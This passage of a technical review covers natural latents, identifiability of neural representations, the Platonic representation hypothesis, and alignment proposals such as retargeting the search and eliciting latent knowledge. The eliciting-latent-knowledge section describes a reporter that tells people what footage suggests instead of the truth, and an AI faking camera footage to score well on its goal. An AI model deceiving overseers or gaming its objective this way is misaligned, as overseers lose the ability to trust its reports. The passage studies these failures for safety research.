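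It was also unclear how these conditions relate to the score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that if the score for every question exceeds its entropy by at most $\varepsilon$, the recovery and independence conditions hold with error $\varepsilon$. The limit on the number of latents does not follow and remains a separate assumption. The converse also needs further conditions, because the score counts a latent even when a question concerns just one observable in its scope. The dice can therefore satisfy Eisenstat's conditions and still score badly on questions about single throws.

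### First tests on language models

Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation. Kirchner extracted candidate latents from language model activations using sparse autoencoders, which learn rarely active features, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Kirchner then attached each candidate to the word positions with which it had mutual information.

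On artificial data with seven known binary latents, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each observable separately. It also did better than PCA on the openings of children's stories. PCA did better on a task where GPT-2 small had to detect that the sixth word of a prompt repeated the first, which was drawn from a list of fifty. Each autoencoder feature picked out a single word, so the four features allowed in the comparison covered very little of the list, while each PCA feature roughly divided the whole list.

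These results also depended on the choice of observables. In random twelve-token windows of web text, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits, perhaps because a given position has no consistent role from one window to the next. Kirchner measured how well the arrangements scored but did not test whether two that score well contain the same latents. One proposed test is to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and compare their features and scopes.

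## Identifiability: whether training fixes the representation

A minimal summary is unique only up to relabelling, but a network has to store it as particular numbers along particular directions of its activity. To read or edit a latent, a researcher needs to find those directions. A latent is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it up to a stated class of transformations. The smaller this class, the more the data determine about the latent's coordinates, in addition to the information it carries.

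### Rotating a Gaussian latent

Suppose a model draws two independent standard normal latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and produces an image from them. A second model uses the latents

$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ before producing the image. The new latents are also independent standard normals, so both models give the images the same distribution. The two pairs carry the same information, since each determines the other. But if $z_1$ is an object's size and $z_2$ its brightness, then $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal blends of the two, and no number of images can show which model is right. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use this kind of rotation to explain why variational autoencoders, a common type of network for learning latents, generally don't recover the true ones.

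The trick depends on the normal distribution. Two independent uniform latents fill a square, and rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond. The new coordinates are dependent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to separate mixed sources. For linear mixtures $X=AZ+\mu$ with additive Gaussian noise, Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the distribution of $X$ determines the sources up to order, scale, sign and shift. The theorem requires that the sources in $Z$ are independent, the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, and no source is a sum that includes independent Gaussian noise.

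### Nonlinear mixtures

No such theorem holds when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the counterexample to a construction that Georges Darmois gave in 1952. For two continuous observables, let

$$u_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad u_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

$u_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of $u_1$, so the two are independent and could be mistaken for the sources. But $u_1$ is just a rescaled copy of the first observable, no matter how thoroughly the true sources were mixed in it. Starting with the second observable generally gives a different pair.

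There are many more solutions. Two independent standard normal latents keep the same joint distribution when each point is rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, because all directions remain equally likely at every distance. Each smooth rule for choosing the angle gives another valid pair of latents. For other continuous distributions, one can rescale each latent to be normal, apply the rotation and reverse the rescaling. According to *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the problem has infinitely many solutions with no trivial relation to one another.

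### Factors that the data leave open

Fixing the coordinates may not be enough to determine a latent. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, studies the factor model

$$x=\Lambda\xi+\epsilon,$$

where $\xi$ holds a few common factors, $\Lambda$ their effects on the observables, and $\epsilon$ the noise. Charles Spearman used a model of this kind to argue that a single factor of general intelligence lies behind scores on different tests. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Wilson pointed out that more than one constructed factor could fill that role.

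The difficulty remains even if someone knows $\Lambda$ and the noise variances exactly and has ruled out rotations. Let $\hat\xi$ be the best estimate of a factor from the data, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with the factor. Add to $\hat\xi$ a random number $\tau$ that is independent of the data and has variance $1-\rho^2$. The result has every property that the model requires of the factor. So does $\hat\xi-\tau$, and the correlation between these two candidates is

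$$2\rho^2-1.$$

If three tests each correlate 0.5 with the factor, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, so the two candidates are uncorrelated. They fit the test scores equally well but can rank the same people quite differently.

In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that this is merely uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which a posterior distribution describes adequately. Peeters agrees that researchers should report the uncertainty but denies that doing so solves the problem. The best estimate of the factor doesn't have the properties that the factor has in the model. In the example, the estimate's variance is 0.5, while the factor's is 1.

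Adding observables does reduce the indeterminacy. With 27 such tests, the correlation between the two candidates is at least 0.8, and with 297 it is 0.98. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of observables goes to infinity, provided that the number of factors stays finite, each factor affects a fixed share of the observables, and its nonzero effects don't shrink towards zero relative to the noise. If the noise terms are also independent, the factor is a natural latent between two halves of an infinite series of tests, just as a coin's bias is for an infinite series of flips.

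### Auxiliary variables

Extra data can also rule out the rotations and twists. Suppose each observation $x$ comes with another observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time segment of a recording. Khemakhem and colleagues consider $n$ latents that are independent given $u$ and a mixing function $f$ with independent noise added to its output. Each latent's distribution belongs to an exponential family with $k$ statistics, and its parameters depend on $u$. Their theorem has four assumptions:

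- The function $f$ never gives the same output for two different sets of latents.
- The characteristic function of the noise (its Fourier transform) is nonzero almost everywhere.
- The statistics of each latent are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
- For some $nk+1$ values of $u$, the $nk$ differences between the first parameter vector and the others are linearly independent.

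If two such models give $x$ the same distribution for every $u$, the statistics of their latents differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. If, in addition, $k\ge2$, the statistics are twice differentiable, and $f$ has all its second-order cross derivatives, then the linear map pairs each latent in one model with a single latent in the other.

The rotated pair shows why the last assumption matters. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ in some time segment, the covariance of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)/2$. The rotated latents are therefore dependent in any segment where the variances differ, so they can be ruled out. If only the means change from segment to segment, the covariance stays at zero and the rotation can't be ruled out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove this exception separately.

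Five latents whose means and variances both change need at least 11 segments. In a simulation with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the latents that Khemakhem and colleagues recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders that ignored the segment labels failed. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), which has an earlier theorem of this type, identifies sufficient variation with $u$ as the assumption that is neither weak nor natural. The theorems also assume unlimited data, so they don't establish how many samples are enough, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out. They don't cover discrete observations such as text either. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed a version that did, but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof.

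### Interventions

Intervening on the latents one at a time is another source of evidence. Suppose the latents behind photographs of a park are the temperature and the number of visitors, and warm days attract more visitors. A perfect intervention on the number of visitors would set it by lottery, regardless of the temperature. An entry fee would be an imperfect intervention, because the number of visitors would still depend partly on the temperature.

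In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) assume that the latents influence one another linearly, without cycles and with Gaussian noise, and that the mixing function is differentiable and one-to-one. They also assume a dataset without interventions and, for each latent, at least one dataset in which a perfect intervention changed that latent alone. Under these assumptions, the data determine the latents up to order and scale, along with the causal graph, even if nobody knows which latent each intervention changed.

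With imperfect interventions, the data determine the latents only up to an invertible linear map. If every intervention on a latent with causes changes something besides that latent's noise, the data also determine which latents are causally upstream of which, but not the full graph. If some latent has no intervention, identifiability fails.

Without the linear Gaussian assumption, identifying the latent variables requires more. One result in the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) needs at least two perfect interventions on each latent variable. A system that learns only from passive observation has no interventional data, and Kim notes that accurate passive prediction does not identify what would happen under other actions without further assumptions.

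### When predictions fix the last layer

For language models and many classifiers, the predictions alone restrict the final representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is a vector of $M$ numbers for the input, called its embedding, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the possible output $y$, called its unembedding. In a language model $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ the next token.

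The *diversity condition* requires $M$ linearly independent embeddings after subtracting the embedding of one reference input, and $M$ linearly independent unembeddings after subtracting the unembedding of one reference output $y_0$. Each set of differences then spans the whole space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so Nielsen and colleagues expect it to meet the condition easily.

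The theorem covers two models with the same $M$, the first of which meets the condition. If they give exactly the same probability to every output for every input, then $f(x)=A\,f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$ and all $x$. The proof compares log-probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

The left side is the same for both models. Writing this equation for $M$ outputs with linearly independent differences gives $M$ linear equations, which can be solved for $f(x)$ as a linear function of $f'(x)$.

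If a linear probe can read a concept from one model's final embedding, another linear probe can therefore read it from the other's. Individual units, distances and angles may still differ. The theorem covers only the last layer, whose embedding carries the same information as the next-token probabilities. A belief state can contain more information, because it also determines the probabilities of later tokens. Identifiability for intermediate layers remains an open problem.

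### Close predictions with dissimilar representations

Trained models never match exactly, and the conclusion can fail when they nearly match. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when there are more than $M$ possible outputs, the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation.

In their construction, the embeddings of each class of inputs cluster near the unembedding of the correct label. The second model has the same clusters but arranges them differently, so different labels are neighbours. Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both models more confident in the correct labels, so their predictions converge, but the embeddings don't move. In a simulation, as the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the best-matched directions of the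 two embeddings, which would be 1 if the embeddings were linearly related, never exceeded 0.001.

KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each output by its probability. If an image almost certainly shows a cat, the divergence barely changes whether the model gives "dog" a thousand or a million times the probability of "spaceship". But the embedding depends on the logarithms of these tiny probabilities, so two models can both come close to the best possible training loss and still have unrelated representations.

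Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation between their embeddings was 0.55. The example illustrates the mechanism but not the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

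A distance that gives unlikely outputs their full weight removes the problem. For each output $y$, let $\psi_y(p)$ be the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The main part of the *log-likelihood variance distance* is

$$\max_y\ \mathrm{SD}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_y(p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_y(p')}\right].$$

The full definition adds a matching term for the reference output, the same terms with inputs and outputs exchanged, and small corrections that make it a true distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 means they are equal up to a linear map. The proof requires invertible covariance matrices, and diversity for every choice of reference point and nearly all the outputs.

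In the simulation, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished, correctly indicating that the models were different. However, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand, and the distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55. Ordinary training also doesn't minimise this distance, although on an artificial task with 4 or 6 classes, the distances between networks shrank and their representations became more similar as layer width increased from 16 to 256 units.

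### Do separately trained networks converge?

Networks might converge in practice even though no theorem guarantees it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, whatever their architecture, data or modality. Under this hypothesis, a language model reading captions and a vision model looking at the matching pictures would come to represent the same items as similar. Huh and colleagues reported that this agreement increases with capability.

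The representations of real models are far from fully aligned. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, put the 2024 measurements at about 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment. Researchers disagree about how much such scores show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results.

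One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities between every pair of items. Its baseline score depends on the networks' width. For $n$ items with unrelated random vectors of $d$ dimensions in each network, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 1,000 items, that is about 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000, so wider networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Choosing the best-matching layers inflates the scores further. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers. If the pairs were independent, a score that an unrelated pair reaches once in a thousand times would be reached by at least one pair in 44% of comparisons between unrelated networks.

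Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling which items correspond and measuring how far the real scores exceed the shuffled ones. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in similarity with model size then largely disappeared for CKA and two other global measures, but survived for three measures of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. The networks increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that only local neighbourhoods converge.

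*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), a reply, shows that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the maximum over layers. Global convergence is therefore an open question, while the evidence for shared neighbourhoods has held up better. Shared neighbours suggest that networks draw many of the same distinctions, but not that one linear map translates between them.

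*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone states which transformations count as relabelling. If any linear map is allowed, a test can be trivial, because a linear map can exactly match any two sets of 500 linearly independent vectors in 1,000 dimensions. If only rotations are allowed, networks with different widths and objectives will generally fail the test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure does not by itself establish what the structure represents. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for world models that predict the effects of actions.

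### A proof for deep linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang prove that representations converge perfectly in a simplified setting. Each network multiplies its input by a fixed invertible matrix, then by a series of trainable matrices, then by another fixed invertible matrix. Two networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and each may see a different invertible linear transformation of the same inputs. Both learn the same labels, a linear function of the original inputs plus independent noise. If every layer is wide enough to represent that function, any hidden layer of one network matches any hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale.

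Minimising the loss doesn't by itself fix the representation. Many different hidden layers can produce the same output, as in the linear networks whose hidden activity could trace an elephant, and most solutions with the lowest loss have hidden layers that don't match each other. Which solution training reaches depends on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights in finite steps on random samples. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) show in *Neural Thermodynamics* that, to a first approximation, these steps add a penalty on the size of the gradient. Ziyin and Chuang find which of the lowest-loss solutions have the smallest penalty.

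A small case shows the effect. Two independent inputs with variance 1 must be reproduced at the output, where each label has independent noise of variance 1. The network has two diagonal layers and sees the inputs multiplied by $z_1$ and $z_2$. If its hidden layer holds $h_1x_1$ and $h_2x_2$, the second layer must multiply them by $1/h_1$ and $1/h_2$. The gradient penalty is then proportional to

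$$(z_1^2+z_2^2)\left(\frac1{h_1^2}+\frac1{h_2^2}\right)+2\,(h_1^2+h_2^2),$$

which is smallest when $h_1=h_2$. The hidden layer has the same shape even if one network sees the first input magnified a hundredfold. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, instead minimises $h_i^2/z_i^2+1/h_i^2$ for each input, which gives $h_i=\sqrt{z_i}$. The magnified input is then ten times larger than the other in the hidden layer, and the match is lost.

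Weight decay is the first of six ways in which Ziyin and Chuang find that the result can fail. The other five are:

- Infinitely small training steps remove the gradient penalty, so the solution depends on the starting weights.
- An invertible transformation of the labels changes the hidden layers, although one of the inputs does not.
- A network may stop at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of the function.
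- Each network's inputs may contain features that the other's lack and that affect the labels.
- The matching solution may lie where the loss curves too steeply for SGD to settle.

All the competing solutions in this proof compute the same function, and the representations converge because the training algorithm selects one of them. This convergence has little to do with discovering the structure of the world. Every hidden layer also has the same representation, because the middle layers do almost no computation, unlike those of a working language model. The theorem does not explain even the partial agreement between the language and vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, because those models learn from different targets.

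## Alignment proposals that assume a canonical latent

Some AI alignment proposals depend on finding a particular concept inside a learned model, so they need more than general similarity between networks. Most rely on some version of five premises: a canonical latent exists, it is unique, the AI represents it, people can find it, and it matches something people care about. The theory of natural latents supports the first three under certain conditions but offers little support for the last two.

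### Aiming an AI's search at a concept

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that small summaries capture most of what matters about distant parts of the physical world, and that many kinds of mind learn the same summaries. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate it with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise soon wipes out any effect a hair could have on the mouse. An animal with different goals would have the same reason to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs.

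In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth turns the hypothesis into a proposal called "retarget the search". Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for the goal they want it to pursue, then find the internal process that searches for plans and rewire it to aim at that concept. If this worked, they would not have to rely on training to produce the right goal, but people would still have to choose that goal. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

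Wentworth also doubts that researchers would find the goal ready-made. They would probably have to express it in terms of the AI's internal concepts, and he guesses that this would be easier for "user intention" than for "human values". His *The Plan* (2023) adds that this translation requires an exact account of both the human concept and the network's structure, and that researchers can't just assume that neurons, or directions of activity, are the units in which a network stores concepts.

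Retargeting is still Wentworth's median plan in the 2025 update of *The Plan*. He describes natural latents as a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but his main work has moved on to finding the next one. His open questions include how minds represent the information in a natural latent, which laws relate high-level variables to each other, and how structure in the environment ends up inside a trained network.

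The proposal also needs a search process whose goal someone can change. In the discussion of the original post, critics doubted that trained networks would contain one, because trying every plan is too slow and the shortcuts that make search efficient may suit only one goal. For instance, a chess program's tables of solved endgames would be useless if its new goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide to any destination. People can also plan for unfamiliar tasks that an employer assigns them. If the critics are right, a canonical latent would be of little use as a target, because the network would be good at planning only for its old goal.

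A reader of the 2025 update also objected that an AI's concepts may not match human values. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different architecture might have little use for them. Even an AI that had these concepts might apply them to new situations differently than people would. Researchers could instead search for whatever people would want after long reflection, but that is complicated, and the reader doubted that an AI would learn it without being taught.

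### The 2023 critique and the replies

Lang and colleagues divide the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims. One is the background claim that the universe allows good summaries. Four concern convergence: most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, these abstractions form a roughly discrete set, a general-purpose mind can learn any of them, and both humans and machine-learning models use them. The other four are mathematical: natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, one can define this information by resampling or by smallest mediators, most information is not redundant, and locality, noise and chaos explain why. Lang and colleagues found many of these claims plausible but thought the theorems directly supported few of them.

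The theorems measure information without accounting for how hard it is to extract. If an AI scrambled a human concept with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and stored the result, its latent would determine the concept exactly, but nobody could read it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said he was already working mainly on the problem. The 2025 update still lists it as open.

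**Choice of variables.** Lang and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of an origin. Suppose both positions are near 5 or both are near −5, each with independent normal scatter of standard deviation 1. The side is a mediator, and one can infer it from either position with a chance of error below one in a million, so it is very nearly an exact natural latent. But the particles can also be described by their average position and the distance vector between them, which are independent, so their only natural latent is a constant. One can now infer the side only from the average, so the theorem no longer guarantees that another agent's latents contain the side.

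Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. An agent's sensors don't normally mix the states of separate patches of space, and how the agent describes each patch internally doesn't affect a natural latent. One critic remained tentatively sceptical, since physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it, and many small local changes of description can add up to one that mixes distant places.

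**Infinite limits.** Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, an early result, describes how information passes along a Markov chain $X_0, X_1, X_2,\dots$. The mutual information $I(X_0;X_t)$ never increases with $t$ and can't fall below zero, so it converges. Lang and colleagues prove that one can then choose summaries $f_t(X_t)$ that keep everything $X_t$ reveals about $X_0$ and also converge to a limit. Wentworth interprets the theorem to mean that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

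The critics objected that most useful concepts apply at finite distances. Someone standing next to a gear can see how fast it turns, but that information does not reach another galaxy. In a simpler case, a bit is passed along a chain and flips with probability 0.01 at each step. The first and last copies share 0.56 bits of information after ten steps, 0.013 bits after a hundred and none in the limit, so one cannot tell from the limit that the bit was useful nearby. Wentworth accepted this point too, and later conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected. Natural latents partly addressed the objection because they come with error bounds, which Wentworth and Lorell call a major piece that had been missing.

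Lang and colleagues found no theorem showing that training or evolution favours shared abstractions, that these abstractions are small, or that they form a discrete set. Wentworth had called the claim about size "basically proven", but agreed that this was too strong. On discreteness, Lang and colleagues pointed out that every patch of a gear reveals both its temperature $T$ and its rotational velocity $\omega$, and therefore any mixture $aT+b\omega$. Nothing in the theory favours $T$ and $\omega$ over these mixtures.

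Later work has partly addressed this. The 2025 update proposes separating the components of a summary by finding which physical chunks each one is natural over. Condensation also attaches latents to sets of observables. If the only observables are patches of the gear, both methods leave $T$ and $\omega$ bundled, because every patch reveals both. Adding patches of the surrounding air could separate them, since air in equilibrium with the gear has the same temperature but doesn't reveal how fast the gear turns. Whether a concept gets its own latent can therefore depend on what else the agents observe.

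**Evidence and precision.** Lang and colleagues also worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experiment, although Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly empirical and had announced a project to test it almost two years before their critique. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already testing it, since tracing how a network transforms its inputs can show what its internal activity means. Wentworth answered that he had run small tests on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that tracing had worked only for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors. He also defended his informal proofs, arguing that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right form for it. The critics had asked for more precision partly because it exposes errors, and others later found a flaw in the 2025 proof about stochastic latents, which supports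 the critics on this point.

A later reviewer of the critique added that the theory needs to address learning theory, because a claim about what all minds learn should account for which abstractions they can learn with limited data and computation.

### Building a readable world model

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) aims to build a powerful world model that is not part of an agent and is written in a language people can read, so that no one has to search inside a neural network. Researchers could consult this model for knowledge that might make advanced AI less dangerous, such as how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence.

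Ruthenis starts from the fact that people understand complicated things, such as an economy or an organism, in small steps. They understand each part, and then the whole in terms of its parts. Because working memory is limited, this could work only if the world really has such a structure. Ruthenis then argues that the shortest exact description of a large and varied body of data would have the same structure, since it would store a single copy of anything that several parts share. A sufficiently strong compression process should therefore find it. If the process measures length in a readable language such as Python, even an unfamiliar vocabulary should come with definitions that people can follow step by step.

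The argument assumes that the shortest description is essentially unique, which can be false even in small cases. Suppose two bits are independent and fair, and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three bits determine the other, so there are three equally short descriptions, each using a different pair of bits. Wentworth told Lang and colleagues that a similar problem might arise for the universe as a whole. Several programs of nearly the shortest length might reproduce everything observed and have very similar structure, yet assign different values to corresponding variables.

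Ruthenis's proposal also assumes that the shortest description of our universe is readable. Ruthenis notes that translating a program into another language adds only a fixed amount to its length, regardless of how long the program is. But one valid translation is an interpreter for the unfamiliar language followed by the original program, which is no easier to read. Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to avoid this, because a neural network has to specify each of its parameters separately. This argument gives some reason to expect readability but doesn't prove it.

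The first of the agenda's three subproblems is to learn an abstraction from many samples of the variables beneath it. Ruthenis thinks the theory for this is well developed and would base a solution on *partial information decomposition*, which splits information into parts that are unique to one variable, shared by several, or available only from several together. Lang and colleagues point out that mathematicians have proved no measure of the shared part can have all the properties researchers wanted, and that many competing definitions now exist. Wentworth told them he did not find the approach useful for his purposes.

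The second subproblem is to recognise known objects wherever they appear in the raw data, since the same raw variable can belong to different things at different times. A cell in the retina, for example, may respond to a tree at one moment and a car the next. The third is to sort raw data into samples from which the system can learn an abstraction. Each of these two subproblems depends on the other, because the system needs abstractions to recognise objects, but can only learn them from samples in which the objects have already been matched up. In 2025 Ruthenis had a conceptual picture of the second but no formal theory, and only preliminary ideas about the third.

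In a later progress report, Ruthenis gave a 50% chance of completing the necessary theory within 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. Ruthenis also wrote that the project could still fail because the compression process would itself be a powerful optimiser and might not be safe, or because making it fast enough might require a discovery as large as deep learning.

### Carrying a concept into another model

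*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what the concepts of one world model refer to in another. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* opens with a grant evaluator describing Wentworth's work as research on this problem, a description the evaluator calls a strawman. Peter de Blanc described a version of the problem in 2011, in which an agent has a goal stated in the terms of its current model and then adopts a better model that lacks those terms. He considered looking for maps between the states of the two models that make them behave as similarly as possible, and using these maps to translate the goal into the new model.

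Such a map may not be unique. Suppose a robot's goal is to stand at the left end of a corridor whose two ends look and behave exactly alike, and its new model divides the corridor more finely than its old one. Mapping the old model's left end to the new model's left end preserves all the behaviour, but so does mapping it to the right end, which would send the robot to the wrong place. A lamp at one end would rule out the second map if both models included it.

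Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a related problem in 2021, *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, hoping it learns to translate what the AI knows. It could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. These two kinds of reporter give the same answers unless someone has fooled the cameras, which is when people most need an accurate answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, where the AI's concepts are very unlike human ones. They therefore assumed only that the AI knows whether the diamond is there, not that it has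 a canonical latent for the diamond.

Natural latents do not solve this problem. Suppose that on half of all days the vault is empty and the footage shows this, and on the other half the footage shows a diamond. On one day in a thousand, the footage shows a diamond only because a thief has taken the real one and faked the image. "The diamond is there" and "the footage shows a diamond" then each have about one bit of entropy, and knowing either one leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the standards of approximate natural latents they are almost the same variable, although they differ on every day with a faked image. A guarantee that two latents nearly determine each other is therefore not enough to distinguish the honest reporter from one that only interprets the footage.

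### How well the premises are supported

| Premise | Retargeting the search | Standalone world models | Ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canonical latent exists | Proved under stated conditions; assumed for any particular goal | Assumed | Assumed for goals carried between models; not required for eliciting knowledge |
| It is unique | Proved for exact natural latents | Assumed | Not required, but something must select the right translation |
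| The AI represents it | Proved under stated conditions, as a function of all the AI's latents; supported by experiment for simple processes | Assumed to follow from compression | Assumed |
| People can find it | Supported by experiment in small networks; otherwise assumed | Assumed | The problem to be solved |
| It matches what people care about | Assumed | Assumed only for useful knowledge | Assumed only for the goal or question at hand |

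The first column lists the conditions of the translation theorem: equal predictions, an agreed split of the data, and latents that mediate across that split.

### Agreeing on the observables and checking for a natural latent

A weaker claim is that a latent is canonical for an agreed family of models and an agreed split of the data. Retargeting could work under this claim if researchers specify the split and confirm that the AI's latents mediate across it. But it would no longer be general, because the guarantee could fail whenever the AI acquired new sensors or began making different predictions. Ruthenis's project loses less because the designer chooses both the language and the observables and doesn't have to agree with a second mind. However, a fixed split isn't enough for the second subproblem, in which the same raw variable keeps moving from one object to another. For the vault, an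 agreed split helps only if the observables include evidence the thief has not faked.

Researchers could also test a concept before relying on it because, as Wentworth and Lorell stress, some distributions have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Testing every latent would be hopeless, but testing one proposed concept is easier because the human concept only needs to be a redund and the AI's latents only need to be a mediator. The entropy inequality for mediators and redunds then bounds the uncertainty about the concept, given the AI's latents, by the sum of one mediation error and two redundancy errors.

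Suppose the observables are a written description of a scene and a photograph of it, and the concept is whether the scene contains a tree. Researchers can show people each one separately and measure how uncertain they are about the tree. They can also measure how much the description helps predict the photograph once the AI's latents are known. If these three errors are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02 bits, the AI's latents leave at most their sum, 0.15 bits, of uncertainty about the tree. Whether two people in a photograph are friends would probably fail the test, because one picture is seldom enough to tell.

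With such a check, retargeting is limited to goals that pass, which may exclude the ones people care about most. The check also applies only to the kind of data researchers tested. Researchers building a standalone world model can run the same test at each stage and use some other description wherever no natural latent exists. They would then no longer be assuming that the whole universe has one privileged structure.

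### Translating with a known error

Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that an imperfect translation is good enough if it is never far wrong. Let $U(x)$ be the true value of an outcome $x$ and $V(x)$ its value according to the translated goal, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best outcome according to $V$, then for any other outcome $x$,

$$U(x^*)\ge V(x^*)-\varepsilon\ge V(x)-\varepsilon\ge U(x)-2\varepsilon.$$

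Optimising the translated goal therefore gives a result at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than optimising the original. This holds only if the error is small for every outcome the search could choose, but the bounds for natural latents are averages over the expected data. With an average error of 0.01 bits, a yes-or-no concept can be completely uncertain in one case in a hundred. If those cases score well on the translated goal, a powerful search may steer towards them and make them common. In the vault example, an AI pursuing "the footage shows a diamond" might do best by faking the footage.

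Retargeting thus works with an approximate translation only if someone can bound the error on every reachable outcome, and no theorem about natural latents provides such a bound. A bound on the average error is more useful for monitoring than for retargeting. An auditor who wants to know what an AI usually represents can tolerate a few errors, as long as nothing is optimising against the audit. Readers of a standalone world model can also tolerate a few errors if they check its important conclusions by other means.

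### Finite lists and sets of candidates

Sometimes people only need to compare a few explanations. In the vault example, the diamond might be in place, a thief might have looped old footage, or a thief might have left a replica. If every possible observation has positive probability under each explanation, two log-likelihood ratios form a minimal sufficient statistic for the three. This statistic is canonical for that list of explanations, whatever internal variables the AI uses.

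With such a list, a version of eliciting latent knowledge can still monitor for known kinds of tampering. But the original problem also includes tricks that people have not imagined and might not understand, and the list doesn't cover those. The summary may even discard the evidence for a fourth explanation. A standalone world model could also answer the listed questions, but Ruthenis wants it to supply ideas that nobody has yet thought to list. The list is of little use for retargeting, because a search over plans can lead to situations that it doesn't cover.

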